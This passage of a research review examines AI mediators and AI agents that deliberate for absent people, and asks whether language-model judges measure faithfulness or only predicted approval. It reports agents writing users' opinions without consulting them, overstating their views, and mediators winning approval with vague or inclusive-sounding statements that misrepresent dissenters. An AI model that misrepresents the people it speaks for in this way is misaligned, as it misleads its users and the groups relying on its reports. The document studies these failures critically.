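| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 | Not reported |

The mediator's drafts beat the press releases in 47 of 62 cases, but no lawmaker rated any of the texts, and some of these results are uncertain. Gudiño-Rosero describes the pattern with speeches as similar overall, yet the FDP's result fell from nine in ten proposals to three in seven. The Centre has one of the best records in the table, although its agents' ratings were only weakly related to the ratings based on its lawmakers' speeches.

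The comparison also favours the mediator because the agents that judged its drafts gave it repeated feedback. The people who wrote the press releases got no feedback, and they were presumably trying to persuade voters and make the party look united.

Gudiño-Rosero acknowledges that a text can score well while hiding disagreement from voters by blending a minority's concerns into a single collective voice. A generated statement in the dissertation, written for the Centre on a proposed climate fund, begins "We oppose the constitutional amendment" and doesn't mention any dissent. Gudiño-Rosero suggests that future statements should give the party's recommendation and then report where its representatives disagree. The G20 leaders combined a joint position with a report of disagreement in this way in Bali.

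The agents' answers could support a more direct measure of faithfulness. An agent that lists two points as aligned, one as missing and one as distorted has produced the same result as the worked example for P4. One could calculate the shares of aligned, missing and distorted points for every draft, and count how often agents gave a favourable verdict on a draft that they also said distorted their position.

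### Incomplete, insincere and outdated opinions

A coverage check treats what a participant wrote as a full account of their views, but people leave things out, especially when they seem too obvious to mention. P5 may not have written that streets should be safe, since nobody disputes it. If the statement calls for safe streets, the checker will count this as a claim P5 never made, even though P5 would welcome it.

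Coverage also depends on how much a participant writes. Half a sentence can fully cover a single claim, but if someone gives ten reasons, any statement of reasonable length will probably cover only a small share of them. The lowest score in a group may therefore belong to whoever wrote the most. Organisers could reduce this problem by asking participants, before they see a draft, to mark the two or three claims that matter most to them.

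Opinions may also be insincere. Gudiño-Rosero notes that politicians shape their records strategically, and that their votes can reflect party discipline instead of their own views. An agent that reproduces such a record accurately may still misrepresent the lawmaker. Members of the public have fewer reasons to pretend, but they might have more if they knew how the mediator worked. For example, if the mediator tried to raise the lowest coverage score in the group, a participant could get more space in the statement by padding an opinion with extra claims. A statement that included the padding would be faithful to what the participant wrote but would mislead readers about the group.

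Participants' opinions can also change during the discussion. Tessler and colleagues report that groups were less divided after using the Habermas Machine, so a final statement may score badly against P4's first opinion because P4 has since changed their mind. The first draft doesn't have this problem, because participants write their opinions before they see it. For later drafts, organisers could collect participants' written opinions again and check the statement against both versions.

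Suppose the final statement has coverage of 0.5 for P4's first opinion and 1 for the second. P4 may have found the other participants' arguments convincing, or may have borrowed phrases from an earlier draft without thinking much about them. The scores are the same in both cases, so someone would have to ask P4 what changed and why.

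## Can a language-model judge stand in for the participant?

Asking every participant about every draft takes time, and a developer who wants to compare thousands of drafts can't do it. Many researchers therefore replace the human rater with a language-model judge, which typically reads the question, one participant's opinion and the statement, and then scores the statement.

The judge may produce that score by reading the two texts and deciding whether one conveys the other, as in a coverage check, or by predicting how the person who wrote the opinion would answer a survey. A model could be good at reading but poor at predicting. Researchers usually test judges against people's own ratings, so most of the evidence is about prediction.

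### DeliberationBank

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, built a data set called DeliberationBank to test judges on summaries of public opinion. It covers ten questions, five with two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, and five open-ended, such as how to improve tipping. For each question, 300 Americans each wrote an opinion, for 3,000 in total. Five language models then summarised sets of these opinions in different sizes, producing 750 summaries.

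A further 4,500 people, six for each summary, wrote their own opinion on the question and then rated the summary on a five-point scale. They rated how far it reflected their perspective ("representativeness"), whether they would approve of policymakers using it to make decisions ("policy approval"), and how informative and neutral it was. They also compared it with another summary of opinions on the same question.

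None of these raters wrote any of the opinions being summarized. A high representativeness rating therefore shows that the summary matches the rater's own view, not that it accurately reports the contributors' views. A summary could be fair to all its contributors and still get a low rating from someone whose view none of them shared. The validation sample in the abortion pilot had the same limitation, but DeliberationBank's raters at least wrote down their own opinions before reading anything, so a judge can work from what they wrote.

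The same people rated representativeness and approval separately, so the data could show how closely the two ratings are correlated. Zhu and colleagues don't report that correlation, but it would be simple to calculate, and they say they will release the data. The result would need careful interpretation because their approval question differs from the one used to train mediators, and people might want policymakers to read a fair summary of views they reject.

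### How well did the judges predict people's ratings?

Zhu and colleagues gave general-purpose language models the raters' opinions and the summaries, and asked for the same ratings. Two of their results seem to conflict. In one comparison, the models' ratings correlate with people's ratings at below 0.4, and the best correlations for representativeness and policy approval are around 0.30 to 0.35. In another, the best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, has a correlation of only about 0.20.

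The higher figures each cover one kind of rating, while the 0.20 is an average across all of them, so weak results for informativeness and neutrality lower it. The same pattern appeared when the researchers put five worked examples in the prompt. GPT-5's correlation was then 0.42 for representativeness, 0.32 for policy approval, 0.23 for neutrality and 0.12 for informativeness. The average is 0.27, which makes GPT-5 look much worse at judging representativeness than it was.

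The researchers also built their own judge, DeliberationJudge, from DeBERTa, a much smaller kind of language model that reads text but doesn't write it. They trained it on 80% of the annotations and tested it on the rest. Its overall correlation with people's ratings was about 0.48, and it took about 0.03 seconds per judgement, compared with more than eight seconds for most of the general models. On representativeness, the rating that matters most here, its correlation was 0.50, a fairly modest lead over GPT-5 with examples.

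A correlation of 0.50 means that the judge's scores account for about a quarter of the variation in people's ratings. Some of the remaining variation is probably noise in the ratings. If people rated the same summary twice and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.6, even a judge that perfectly predicted everyone's true opinion of the summary could only reach a correlation of √0.6, or about 0.77. Noise is a real concern because many of the raters in Bakker and colleagues' experiment were inconsistent. Without repeat ratings, we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.50 and a perfect correlation is due to the judge's errors.

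People's ratings also depend on things they didn't write down. Someone who wrote two sentences about tariffs may reject a summary because of a third point they never mentioned, which no judge could predict from those sentences. A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that a judge reads badly. To check, researchers could ask careful human readers to rate the same summaries from the same written opinions. If those readers' ratings also had a correlation of only 0.5 with the participants' own, the written opinions would be what limits the judge.

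### Ranking models, and new topics

A judge that makes many mistakes about individuals might still help choose between mediators, because the mistakes could average out. Zhu and colleagues checked whether DeliberationJudge ranked the five models that wrote the summaries in the same order as people. The rank correlation was 1.00 for informativeness, 0.90 for both neutrality and policy approval, and 0.60 for representativeness.

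With only five models, these figures are very uncertain. A judge whose only mistake was swapping the models in first and third place would score 0.60, and a judge that ranked the five at random would score at least 0.60 about 17.5% of the time. So the result is compatible with both a useful judge and one that can't tell the models apart, and it is weakest for the rating closest to faithfulness.

A larger problem is that the judge doesn't transfer well to new topics. On two new questions, one about banning phones in schools and the other about flexible work, DeliberationJudge's rank correlation with people's representativeness ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.20. The lower figure is rough because only 200 people rated those summaries, but the correlation for a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the original topics also fell, from 0.29 to 0.16. A group that uses a mediator will usually discuss a topic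 outside the ten the judge was trained on. Collecting a few hundred new ratings for each topic would help, but then the judge would save participants much less time.

Zhu and colleagues then used DeliberationJudge to score 18 models' summaries, this time comparing each summary with the opinions that went into it. Average scores rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. The rise is odd if the scores measure faithfulness to contributors, because each person's share of the input falls from a tenth to a hundredth. It may have occurred because the averages include informativeness, or because the judge learned from its outside raters to give higher scores to summaries broad enough to match almost anyone's opinion.

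### Judging the average person

Two studies of other tasks found that language models are good at matching the average of several people's judgements. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four people and a language model labelled the stance of 40 statements from deliberations. The researchers left out each person in turn and checked whether that person or the model was closer to the average of the other three. The model was closer in 36 of 160 comparisons, the person was closer in 10, and they tied in 114.

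*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) found something similar for ratings of chatbot answers that contained advertisements. GPT-5's ratings correlated with the group's average better than those of 29 out of 36 individual raters, and matched it about as well as the combined ratings of two people. The paper suggests that modern models learn people's aggregate preferences, while each person's ratings also contain individual quirks. Adding people to a panel improved its match with the group a lot, but averaging several language-model judges helped only a little, presumably because the models tend to make the same mistakes.

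The stance result is encouraging for coverage checks. Whether a sentence supports or opposes a closure is a fact about the sentence, so differences between readers are mostly errors, and the average of their answers is a sensible target. But an average is the wrong target for predicting whether P5 would say that a statement represents P5, because a judge that always gives the typical participant's answer will be least accurate for atypical participants.

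### Do minority opinions score lower?

Zhu and colleagues used their judge to check whether summaries represent unusual opinions less well. They grouped opinions by stance for one two-sided question and by theme for one open-ended question, then calculated an embedding for each opinion and picked out those far from their neighbours in the group. An opinion could therefore count as unusual because of its reasoning even if its conclusion was common. For example, one participant said tariffs were good because they restart conversations about race. In another unusual response, a participant said they used AI for help with fermenting kombucha.

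Across all ten questions, these opinions scored about 0.036 lower for representativeness than the rest, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers compared the same number of randomly chosen opinions with the others, the gap was only 0.001, so the difference isn't just a result of comparing a small group with a large one. The difference was similar across the models that wrote the summaries, ranging from 0.031 to 0.040.

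The gap of 0.036 is small in absolute terms. The judge's scale from 0 to 1 covers eight points of the raters' scale, which the researchers had extended to fit in the comparisons between summaries, so the gap is about 0.3 of a rating point. But it is an average, so a few people's opinions could still have been left out completely.

The researchers also asked 1,000 new participants on each of two questions whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. Opinions from people who said yes scored lower too, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. The two methods identified almost entirely different people, so a mediator that protected one group could easily miss the other. Some people who felt they were in a minority had written fairly ordinary opinions, while the kombucha brewer did not feel they were in one.

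The random control doesn't show that the summaries cause the gap. DeliberationJudge would produce the same gap if it gave low scores to unusual opinions whatever the summary contained. This is plausible because its training data contained few such opinions and it did worse on unfamiliar topics. One could test this by adding a sentence about fermenting kombucha to a summary and measuring how much the judge's score for that participant rises. Comparing the judge's scores with the human ratings would also help, since some of the 4,500 raters must have held unusual opinions.

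(The same judge found no consistent advantage for opinions near the start of the input, unlike Deas and McKeown, who found that models drew more on early passages. But if the judge is insensitive to what a summary says about one person, it could miss an effect of this kind.)

### Habermolt, where the participant is absent

Judges matter even more when there is no participant to ask. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for people who aren't there. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It looks through the open deliberations on a schedule the user sets and joins those where it decides it knows enough. It then writes an opinion for the user, may propose a consensus statement, and ranks everyone's proposals. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses, picks the winner.

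A user's view can also get lost on the platform because the agent writes the "stated opinion". In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Opinions in the same deliberation had an average cosine similarity of 0.745 when agents wrote them from their notes, and 0.649 when agents first interviewed their users on the topic. The comparison is tentative because only 33 opinions came from interviews, but it suggests that some agents wrote what a language model would say on the topic without a user's input.

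Interviews can also distort views. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys give the example of a parent asked about banning social media for under-15s. The parent leans towards a ban if the agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

### Two judges, two answers

Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a consensus statement, using the same opinions from ten deliberations. Their baseline was a statement that a language model wrote from all the opinions in one go. For each agent, a judge read the agent's opinion and its notes about the user, then chose between the baseline and a statement from one of the other methods. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted only the choices that stayed the same. They ran all the comparisons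 with two judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. A third model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the new statements, to avoid bias from a judge rating its own writing.

The judges also scored how "actionable" each statement was, on a scale where 1 is a pure principle, 3 is a concrete measure with something important missing, and 5 is a text that reads like legislation.

| Method | Chosen over the baseline, GPT judge | Chosen over the baseline, Claude judge | Actionable, GPT judge | Actionable, Claude judge |
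|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% (by definition) | 50% (by definition) | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| One go, told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| One go, told to find a strongly held position | 42% | 71% | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Habermolt's own method | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Agents' rankings counted with a Bradley-Terry model | 57% | 88% | 2.3 | 1.6 |

The other five methods did worse than the baseline under both judges.

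When the researchers told the model writing the statement to be specific, the GPT judge chose that statement over the baseline in 26% of cases, while the Claude judge chose it in 87%. The agents' notes, their opinions and the statements were the same for both judges. A developer who used only one judge would have gotten a clear answer about whether specific statements represent people better, but that answer would have depended on which judge they used. The paper plots the average of the two judges' results, which is far from both.

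The judges disagree about whether the specific statement is better or worse than the baseline, which is the decision a developer might need to make. This disagreement is easy to miss because they rank the ten methods in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.92), with Habermolt's method first and the same two methods last.

The two judges may differ because the Claude judge favors detail in general or the GPT judge penalizes it. Their counts may also cover different agents, since each count excludes that judge's inconsistent choices. Or the judges may have applied different standards for what it means to represent somebody. Telling a model to name who does what by when encourages it to add details that nobody asked for. If the GPT judge treated those additions as distortions, it had a good reason to reject the statement. The Claude judge may instead have treated them as a fuller expression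 of what the user wanted, which would be a reason to choose the statement, though not one based on what the opinion said.

### The trade-off with specific proposals

Low and colleagues conclude that there is a tradeoff between making a statement representative and making it specific. To seem close to every agent's view, a statement has to stay near what they all share, which makes it general. If it names an institution or a deadline, some agents won't endorse it.

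The size of this trade-off depends almost entirely on the judge. Under the GPT judge, the specific statement scores 1.7 points higher than Habermolt's method for being actionable, but it beats the baseline in only 26% of cases, compared with 62% for Habermolt's method. Under the Claude judge, it scores 1.4 points higher and beats the baseline in 87% of cases, compared with 93%, so a designer who trusted that judge would probably choose the specific statement.

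The argument for a trade-off also fits approval better than faithfulness. A statement that includes a deadline loses approval when other people refuse to endorse the deadline. But a report can be as specific as its writer likes without misrepresenting anyone, as long as it makes clear who wants what. Statement B, the report on closing the city centre to cars, is more detailed than statement A and far more faithful. The conflict arises when a statement must be written as "we", and all ten methods were designed to produce such statements.

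### Faithfulness or predicted preference?

The judge in Habermolt chooses which of two statements better represents a participant. There are reasons to suspect that its choices mostly predict which statement the participant would prefer, although the task appears to be about faithfulness.

The judge reads both the user's opinion and the agent's notes on the user's general values. Those values help predict which statement the user will like, but they are little help in judging whether a statement conveys what the user said on this question. The judge must also choose between two statements even when neither contains the user's view, and the natural choice is then the one the user would mind less.

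The result for Habermolt's own method supports the same conclusion. Its statements had already won an election in which agents ranked proposals by how well they aligned with the user's "values and preferences". If a second model with the same notes finds that those statements represent users best, it may only be repeating the agents' predictions. Low and Duys compare the process to a popularity contest that produces bland statements nobody objects to. Such statements could easily be the most acceptable to users, but it would be strange if they were the most faithful.

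On the other hand, preference and faithfulness often coincide, and a judge that reads an opinion closely will notice a reversed position. The evidence here is circumstantial. A pair of statements chosen to separate the two would be more informative. In the invented dispute, P5 opposes the closure because a disability makes a car necessary. Suppose a judge has to choose between these:

- Statement B, which reports both sides and includes P5's reason
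- "We oppose closing the centre to private cars, because shops would lose trade."

P5 might well prefer the second text, which takes P5's side and leaves out the opponents' case. But the second text gives P4's reason instead of P5's, while statement B gives P5's verdict and reason. A judge that measures faithfulness should therefore pick B for P5, while one that predicts preference should usually pick the second text. Habermolt's comparison contained no pair like this because none of its methods writes reports.

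A developer could also make the task clearer in the prompt by giving the judge the opinion without the notes and asking which of the opinion's claims each statement covers. If two judges disagreed about a claim, a person could check it against the text. If the judges only chose between two statements, the person would have no specific claim to check.

### Users rarely correct their agents

Habermolt lets users edit anything their agent has written. In principle, this makes each user the final judge of whether the agent represents them, and a correction is good evidence that the agent didn't represent them. But only eight of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent had ever revised one.

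The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked, so their silence can't count as acceptance. Low and Duys lean towards the second explanation, since people have little reason to check their agent if the deliberation won't change anything. Silence here is a weaker signal than in the choice-blindness experiments, where people missed reversals of their views but had at least read them aloud. The platform also emails users each week about something their agent did that a language-model judge has flagged as likely to misrepresent them, so even the reminder to check depends on a judge.

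The few corrections show what can go wrong. Low and colleagues collected 15 critiques that users gave their agents, about half of them after an email asking for a review. Some users toned down claims that were too strong, for instance by changing AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others wanted a second consideration alongside the one the agent had chosen. One user couldn't understand the agent's opinion at all and asked for simpler language.

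The instructions to the agents may be partly responsible. They tell an agent to open with a clear claim, avoid hedging phrases and not present both sides, because the designers wanted to avoid generic opinions. An agent that follows them will overstate the view of a user with mixed feelings. A judge that compares a consensus statement with the agent's opinion cannot detect the overstatement, and could even give a lower score to a statement that restored the user's caution.

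The researchers also point out that a user who edits an opinion may be correcting the agent's mistake or may have changed their mind. The platform doesn't record which, though it could ask with one extra click.

### Would the stand-in lead to the same outcome?

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* proposes that a stand-in is good if the group reaches an outcome equivalent to the one it would have reached with the real person. By this standard, a stand-in might not need to match the person's words or ratings. The paper argues that judging a stand-in by how closely its words match the person's is too strict, because differences of style don't matter if the mediator ignores them, but also too lax, because small errors can grow as the stand-in's contribution passes through several rounds.

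The paper measures how far stand-ins fall short with this formula, in slightly simplified notation:

gap = max over τ and Q of L(E[Q(ω) with the people], E[Q(ω) with the stand-ins])

Here ω is the final statement, and Q(ω) lists how good that statement is for each participant. E averages over the statements that the process might produce. L measures the difference between the two lists, and τ is the procedure that turns contributions into a statement. The maximum means that stand-ins have to do well under every procedure and every way of valuing outcomes that the tester wants to consider, and a gap of 0 would be perfect.

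The experiment tested a much narrower case, in which models replaced people only at the critique stage. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Chinchilla, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, on opinions and critiques from mediated discussions. The models then critiqued the draft based on each participant's real opinion, and a reward model predicted how much each participant would agree with the revised statement. Predicted agreement fell little or not at all when the fine-tuned models replaced people, but it fell significantly when the models had no fine-tuning.

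Q in this experiment is predicted agreement, so the test shows that stand-ins preserve predicted approval, but not whether the revised statements were equally faithful. The paper acknowledges that a good representative ultimately needs endorsement from the people it represents, and recommends its stand-ins for simulations but not for real decisions.

One printed example shows how much the criterion can miss. A participant had accepted a mandatory wealth tax but warned that rich people would leave if it was too severe. The larger stand-in made the same point. The smaller one left out this warning, the participant's only objection, and wrote that it agreed with the draft, which "captures the nuances of the issue well". Yet replacing a single critique with one from either stand-in made little difference to the revised statement. The researchers attribute this to the mediator's tendency to disregard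 outlying critiques.

So a stand-in can pass the test because the mediator ignored the participant. If a mediator ignores P5's disability, a stand-in that never mentions it leads to the same statement as P5 would. The formula guards against this by taking a maximum over procedures, since a tester could include one that gives P5's critique real weight. An experiment with one mediator doesn't have that protection. The criterion tests whether a stand-in changes the result, but someone still has to check whether the result was fair to P5.

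When agents replace whole groups, the outcomes can differ widely. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) used data from 100 human groups that had discussed a Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao gave each participant's initial answer to a language-model agent and had the agents hold the discussion again. In a comparison covering 98 of the groups, the agents reached full consensus more often than the people did, by 34 percentage points with ordinary chat models and 44 with reasoning models. About a fifth of the human participants never posted, whereas the agents almost always did, but the gaps were nearly the same in 45 groups where Shao matched participation. The size of the gap may not carry over to political disputes, since the puzzle has a right answer. Still, the agents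 agreed far too often even though they started from people's real answers, which is a worrying error in a system meant to find out whether a group agrees.

The outcome criterion can also apply to judges. A judge meets it if its scores lead a developer to the same statement as the participants' own answers would, even if it gets some individual ratings wrong. This is an easier standard than a high correlation with individuals' ratings, and in some ways a more relevant one. Habermolt's two judges can't both meet it, because one's scores would lead the developer to keep the baseline and the other's to replace it with the specific statement. To find out which judge is right, users could read both statements and choose the one that better conveys what they told their agent. A few dozen answers would be enough to distinguish 26% from 87%.

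## Where do faithfulness and approval come apart?

If people approved of every statement that conveyed their position, and of no others, a judge that predicted approval would also measure faithfulness. There are at least five ways in which the two can separate. The first four can leave approval higher than faithfulness, and the last does the reverse:

| | Approval | Faithfulness to the stated opinion | Does the participant know about the gap? |
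|---|---|---|---|
| The statement is vague | High | Low | Usually not |
| The participant feels included | High | Could be low | Usually not |
| The participant has changed their mind | High | Low, but high for the new opinion | Not always |
| The participant accepts a compromise | High | Low | Yes |
| The statement reports the participant's dissent | Low | High | Yes |

A participant who knows about the gap can report it to a researcher. In the first three cases, to find the gap, someone usually has to compare the statement with what the participant wrote.

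### Vague statements

A vague statement can win approval because it contains nothing to object to. The experiment with Agora, a tool for practising policy writing, comes closest to testing this, although its support scores were simulated. Ravi and colleagues first had an AI interview 90 Americans about the minimum wage and about whether companies should favour domestic over foreign applicants. Then 44 university students wrote policies on both topics and revised them to maximise support, with a $50 bonus for the most popular. GPT-4.1, rather than the interviewees, scored the drafts by reading each interview and predicting, from 0 to 100, how much that person would agree.

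All the students could see how predicted support was spread across the interviewees. Some could also open a profile of each interviewee and hear clips of that person's experiences and reasons. The rest saw generic icons instead.

The researchers scored the quality of each policy separately from its support:

Q = V × (S/3 + J/2 + P) / 3

V is 1 for a genuine policy statement and 0 for nonsense. S is specificity (0 to 3), J is justification (0 to 2), and P is 1 if the policy acknowledges competing concerns and 0 otherwise. According to the rubric, an ambiguous statement such as "the wage should be fair" may have high support but low quality. In the invented dispute over closing a city centre to cars, statement A, which calls for a clean, safe and open centre, would score about 0. Statement C, the joint position with exemptions, would score about 0.56 (2 for specificity, 0 for justification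 and 1 for competing concerns).

Predicted support rose from about 50% to between 70% and 75% in both groups of students. Average quality was 0.46 for students with the profiles and 0.35 for those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Ravi and colleagues conclude that quality and popularity were not equivalent. One student without profiles described adding words that "kind of mask the meaning of the statement itself". A student with profiles said "the less you say, it seems better".

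The students' remarks are better evidence about vagueness than the scores. Average specificity was nearly the same in the two groups, at 1.68 and 1.57 out of 3. The clearest difference was in acknowledging competing concerns (0.59 against 0.31), which accounts for about four fifths of the gap in quality under the formula. So the policies from students without profiles were mainly more one-sided rather than vaguer, and they did just as well.

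GPT-4.1 also simulated the support, and its predictions may overstate or understate how much people like vague wording. The predictions matched 82% of the interviewees' real votes, but that check covered only the two policies on which they had voted. The rubric also doesn't measure faithfulness. Statement B, which reports both sides, would score lower for taking no clear stance, although it is the most faithful of the three. The evidence that vagueness raises approval at the expense of faithfulness is therefore indirect, as is the evidence from the Forer effect.

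### Feeling included

People may also approve of a text because the process made them feel included. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, studied this in two experiments with 879 participants (the few who took part twice are counted twice). In five-minute live text chats, groups of three discussed how to divide donations between charities. The donations totaled $7,200 in real money, and each group's choices affected where it went.

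The first experiment, with 204 people, compared three language models as facilitators. In the second, 675 people each took part in three rounds. One had a facilitator that summarised the discussion, one had a facilitator with instructions to fix problems such as premature agreement, and one had no facilitator. Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement within groups, but participants preferred it. Parisi and colleagues call part of this preference an "illusion of inclusion". These are the results behind that phrase, all from the second experiment:

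| | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Problem-fixing facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written comments praising inclusivity, from people who preferred this version | None | 90 | 106 |
| "I felt heard and understood during the discussion" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Messages from participants per round | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality (variance in the number of messages per member) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

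The evidence that the facilitators made people feel included comes from written comments. Participants' ratings of whether they felt heard were no different with a facilitator, or slightly lower. Parisi and colleagues describe inclusivity as the main reason for preferring a facilitator, but it ranks first only when the comments about both facilitators are combined. People who preferred the summariser more often praised the structure it gave the discussion (141 comments) than its inclusivity, and those who preferred the other facilitator more often praised its questions (134). The researchers also report that participants had greater trust in the process, but none of the survey questions they list is about trust.

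The experiments measured how evenly members shared the talking. They are direct evidence that people can describe a discussion as inclusive when nobody has gained a larger share of it. But "illusion" may be too strong, because a summary can convey a quiet member's view correctly without that member typing any more, and the member would then have good reason to feel included. The experiments did not measure whether the summaries were accurate, so they provide only indirect evidence about faithfulness.

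The facilitators also affected where the money went. The average share for one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-fixing facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the summariser. Each round involved three charities, so an even split would have been about 33% each. The analysis was exploratory, but transcripts suggest the shares may have changed because facilitators often repeated one member's unusual proposal, which made it more prominent and perhaps more respectable. Repeating a proposal can represent that member faithfully but still mislead the group about what its members want.

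### Replies that make people feel heard

In earlier research on emotional support, *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), people who had described a difficult situation were randomly given a reply from either an AI or a person. The AI's replies made them feel more heard, but people felt less heard if they believed a reply came from AI, whoever had written it. When the labels were accurate, the two effects roughly cancelled out and people felt equally heard by both, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. This comparison is the most relevant to mediation, where participants normally know that a machine wrote the statement. USC Marshall, the researchers' business school, notes that the human writers were untrained.

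Later studies have largely repeated both findings. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, cite a review in which all 19 effect sizes favoured AI replies. In the first three studies of *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose a person over an AI to reply to them 57% to 62% of the time, but felt more heard when they chose the AI. The AI's advantage was 0.84 points on an agreement scale in one study and 0.21 in another, which used human replies selected for quality, including some by crisis responders. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), however, describe the answers from the wider research on social support from AI as conflicting.

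These results don't establish that the replies were accurate. Wenger and colleagues calculated "feeling heard" from how strongly readers agreed that a reply made them feel comforted, cared for and validated. A reader could strongly agree with all three even if the reply got the problem wrong. But recipients in the 2024 experiment also rated how accurate the replies were, and the AI did better on that too, so replies that make people feel heard may often be accurate as well.

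In the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, at least 97% of each model's replies paraphrased what the person had written, and at least 90% reassured the person that their feelings were reasonable. Most replies followed the same template, with paraphrase and reassurance before advice or information. A mediator could use the template in a joint position: "We understand that some of us worry about getting around, and those worries are reasonable. We support closing the centre." This might make P5, who needs a car because of a disability, feel heard, although it omits the disability and counts P5 as a supporter.

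The researchers counted paraphrases without checking whether they were accurate. A faithful statement also needs accurate paraphrasing, so a mediator that wins approval by paraphrasing may deserve it. This evidence is again indirect, because a reply to one person doesn't have to satisfy the other members of a group.

### Changed minds

Groups that used the Habermas Machine became less divided, which is direct evidence that opinions shift during mediation. A statement may therefore match what a participant thinks afterward but misrepresent what they wrote half an hour earlier. We lack a study that scores the same statements for faithfulness to both the earlier and the later opinion, so we don't know how large the gap is.

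Just reading a text can change someone's view. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages moved their views by almost 10 points, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author. A label that makes people feel less heard may therefore do little to protect them from persuasion. A consensus statement need not argue for a position, as these messages did, but it may still persuade people because it is written in the name of their own group.

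It matters whether a participant's view changed through learning or persuasion. A participant learns when they meet a fact or reason that they would still accept after thinking it over. Persuasion, in the narrow sense used here, means that the wording or the pressure to agree changes their view without giving them such a reason. Shao could separate agreement on the solution from agreement on an error because the groups in that study were solving a puzzle with a right answer. A dispute about cars has no such answer, but recording participants' opinions at several times can provide some of the evidence about why their views changed.

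Suppose participants rate their support for the closure from 1 to 7 before mediation (x₀), straight afterwards (x₁) and six weeks later (x₂). The share of the change that lasts is

(x₂ − x₀) / (x₁ − x₀)

If P4, who opposes the closure for the sake of the shops, goes from 2 to 5 and then back to 3, a third of the change has lasted. The possible explanations depend on the pattern:

| Straight afterwards | Six weeks later | Possible explanations |
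|---|---|---|
| Changed | Still changed | Learning, or persuasion that lasted |
| Changed | Back to the first view | Brief persuasion, politeness towards the group, or a forgotten argument |
| Unchanged | Changed | Later reflection, or events since the discussion |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No change of mind, so approval must have another source |

A change that fades is a reason to doubt that the participant learned much, but a lasting change doesn't prove learning, because people can also remember a misleading argument for weeks. If P4 explained what changed, the explanation would be weak evidence by itself, because participants in the choice-blindness experiments argued fluently for views they had never held.

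Adding a comparison group that gives opinions at the same three times without mediation would help, because opinions can change for other reasons. News may shift everyone's opinions, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time because chance contributed to the first.

Researchers could also vary the wording, giving half of the groups a statement that leans towards the closure and the other half one that leans against it, with the same facts and the same account of members' views in both. If participants are learning from each other, the two halves should end up with similar opinions. If their opinions instead follow the lean of the statement they read, the wording has persuaded them, and any difference between the halves after six weeks shows that the persuasion lasted.

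Participants should also write out their opinions each time, because P4's rating can return to 3 even though P4 now opposes the closure for a different reason. Only the written opinions would show that change.

### Compromise

P5 may approve of statement C, which supports the closure but exempts disabled drivers, while knowing that it isn't what P5 wrote. This is probably the least troubling of the five cases, because people who need to act together have good reason to approve of a text that none of them would have written alone. Gilbert's joint acceptance allows for this. Low and colleagues found that specific proposals lost some agents' support, and they designed Habermolt to produce "a shared position the group can act on".

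People can almost certainly approve a statement as a compromise, but there is little evidence of how much of the approval for mediated statements comes from compromise. In the charity experiments, the researchers told participants that groups in closer agreement would have more influence over the real donations. The median agreement score after discussion was 100 out of 100, so in at least half of the rounds all three members chose identical allocations. Presumably some members had come to share a view or had agreed from the start, while others had settled to gain influence, but the allocations don't show which members did which. Participants also rated how strongly they felt about their final allocation. If those who had moved furthest felt least strongly, that would suggest compromise.

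Agora's students gave sensible accounts of how to compromise, but the only acceptance of the results came from GPT-4.1. One student began by chasing the highest score and later tried to find an understanding between two groups of interviewees. Another responded to concerns about skilled workers by proposing a general rise in the minimum wage, with a higher minimum for first responders. A third thought consensus was possible if it meant a majority were more than 75% satisfied, but not if everyone had to be fully happy.

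Organisers could identify a compromise by asking P5, before the vote, what the statement leaves out or gets wrong about P5's opinion, and comparing the answer with a coverage check. If P5 names the missing points and approves anyway, P5 has compromised. If P5 can't name them but still approves, the approval has another explanation, such as vague wording or a change of mind.

Someone who disagrees with a statement may still be willing to accept it as the group's position, so it would also help to ask about agreement and acceptance separately.

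### Accurate reports of dissent

In the last case, a participant can disapprove of a statement that represents them faithfully. Statement B reports that two people oppose the closure and gives P5's reason, but P5 may still reject the statement because the majority favours the closure.

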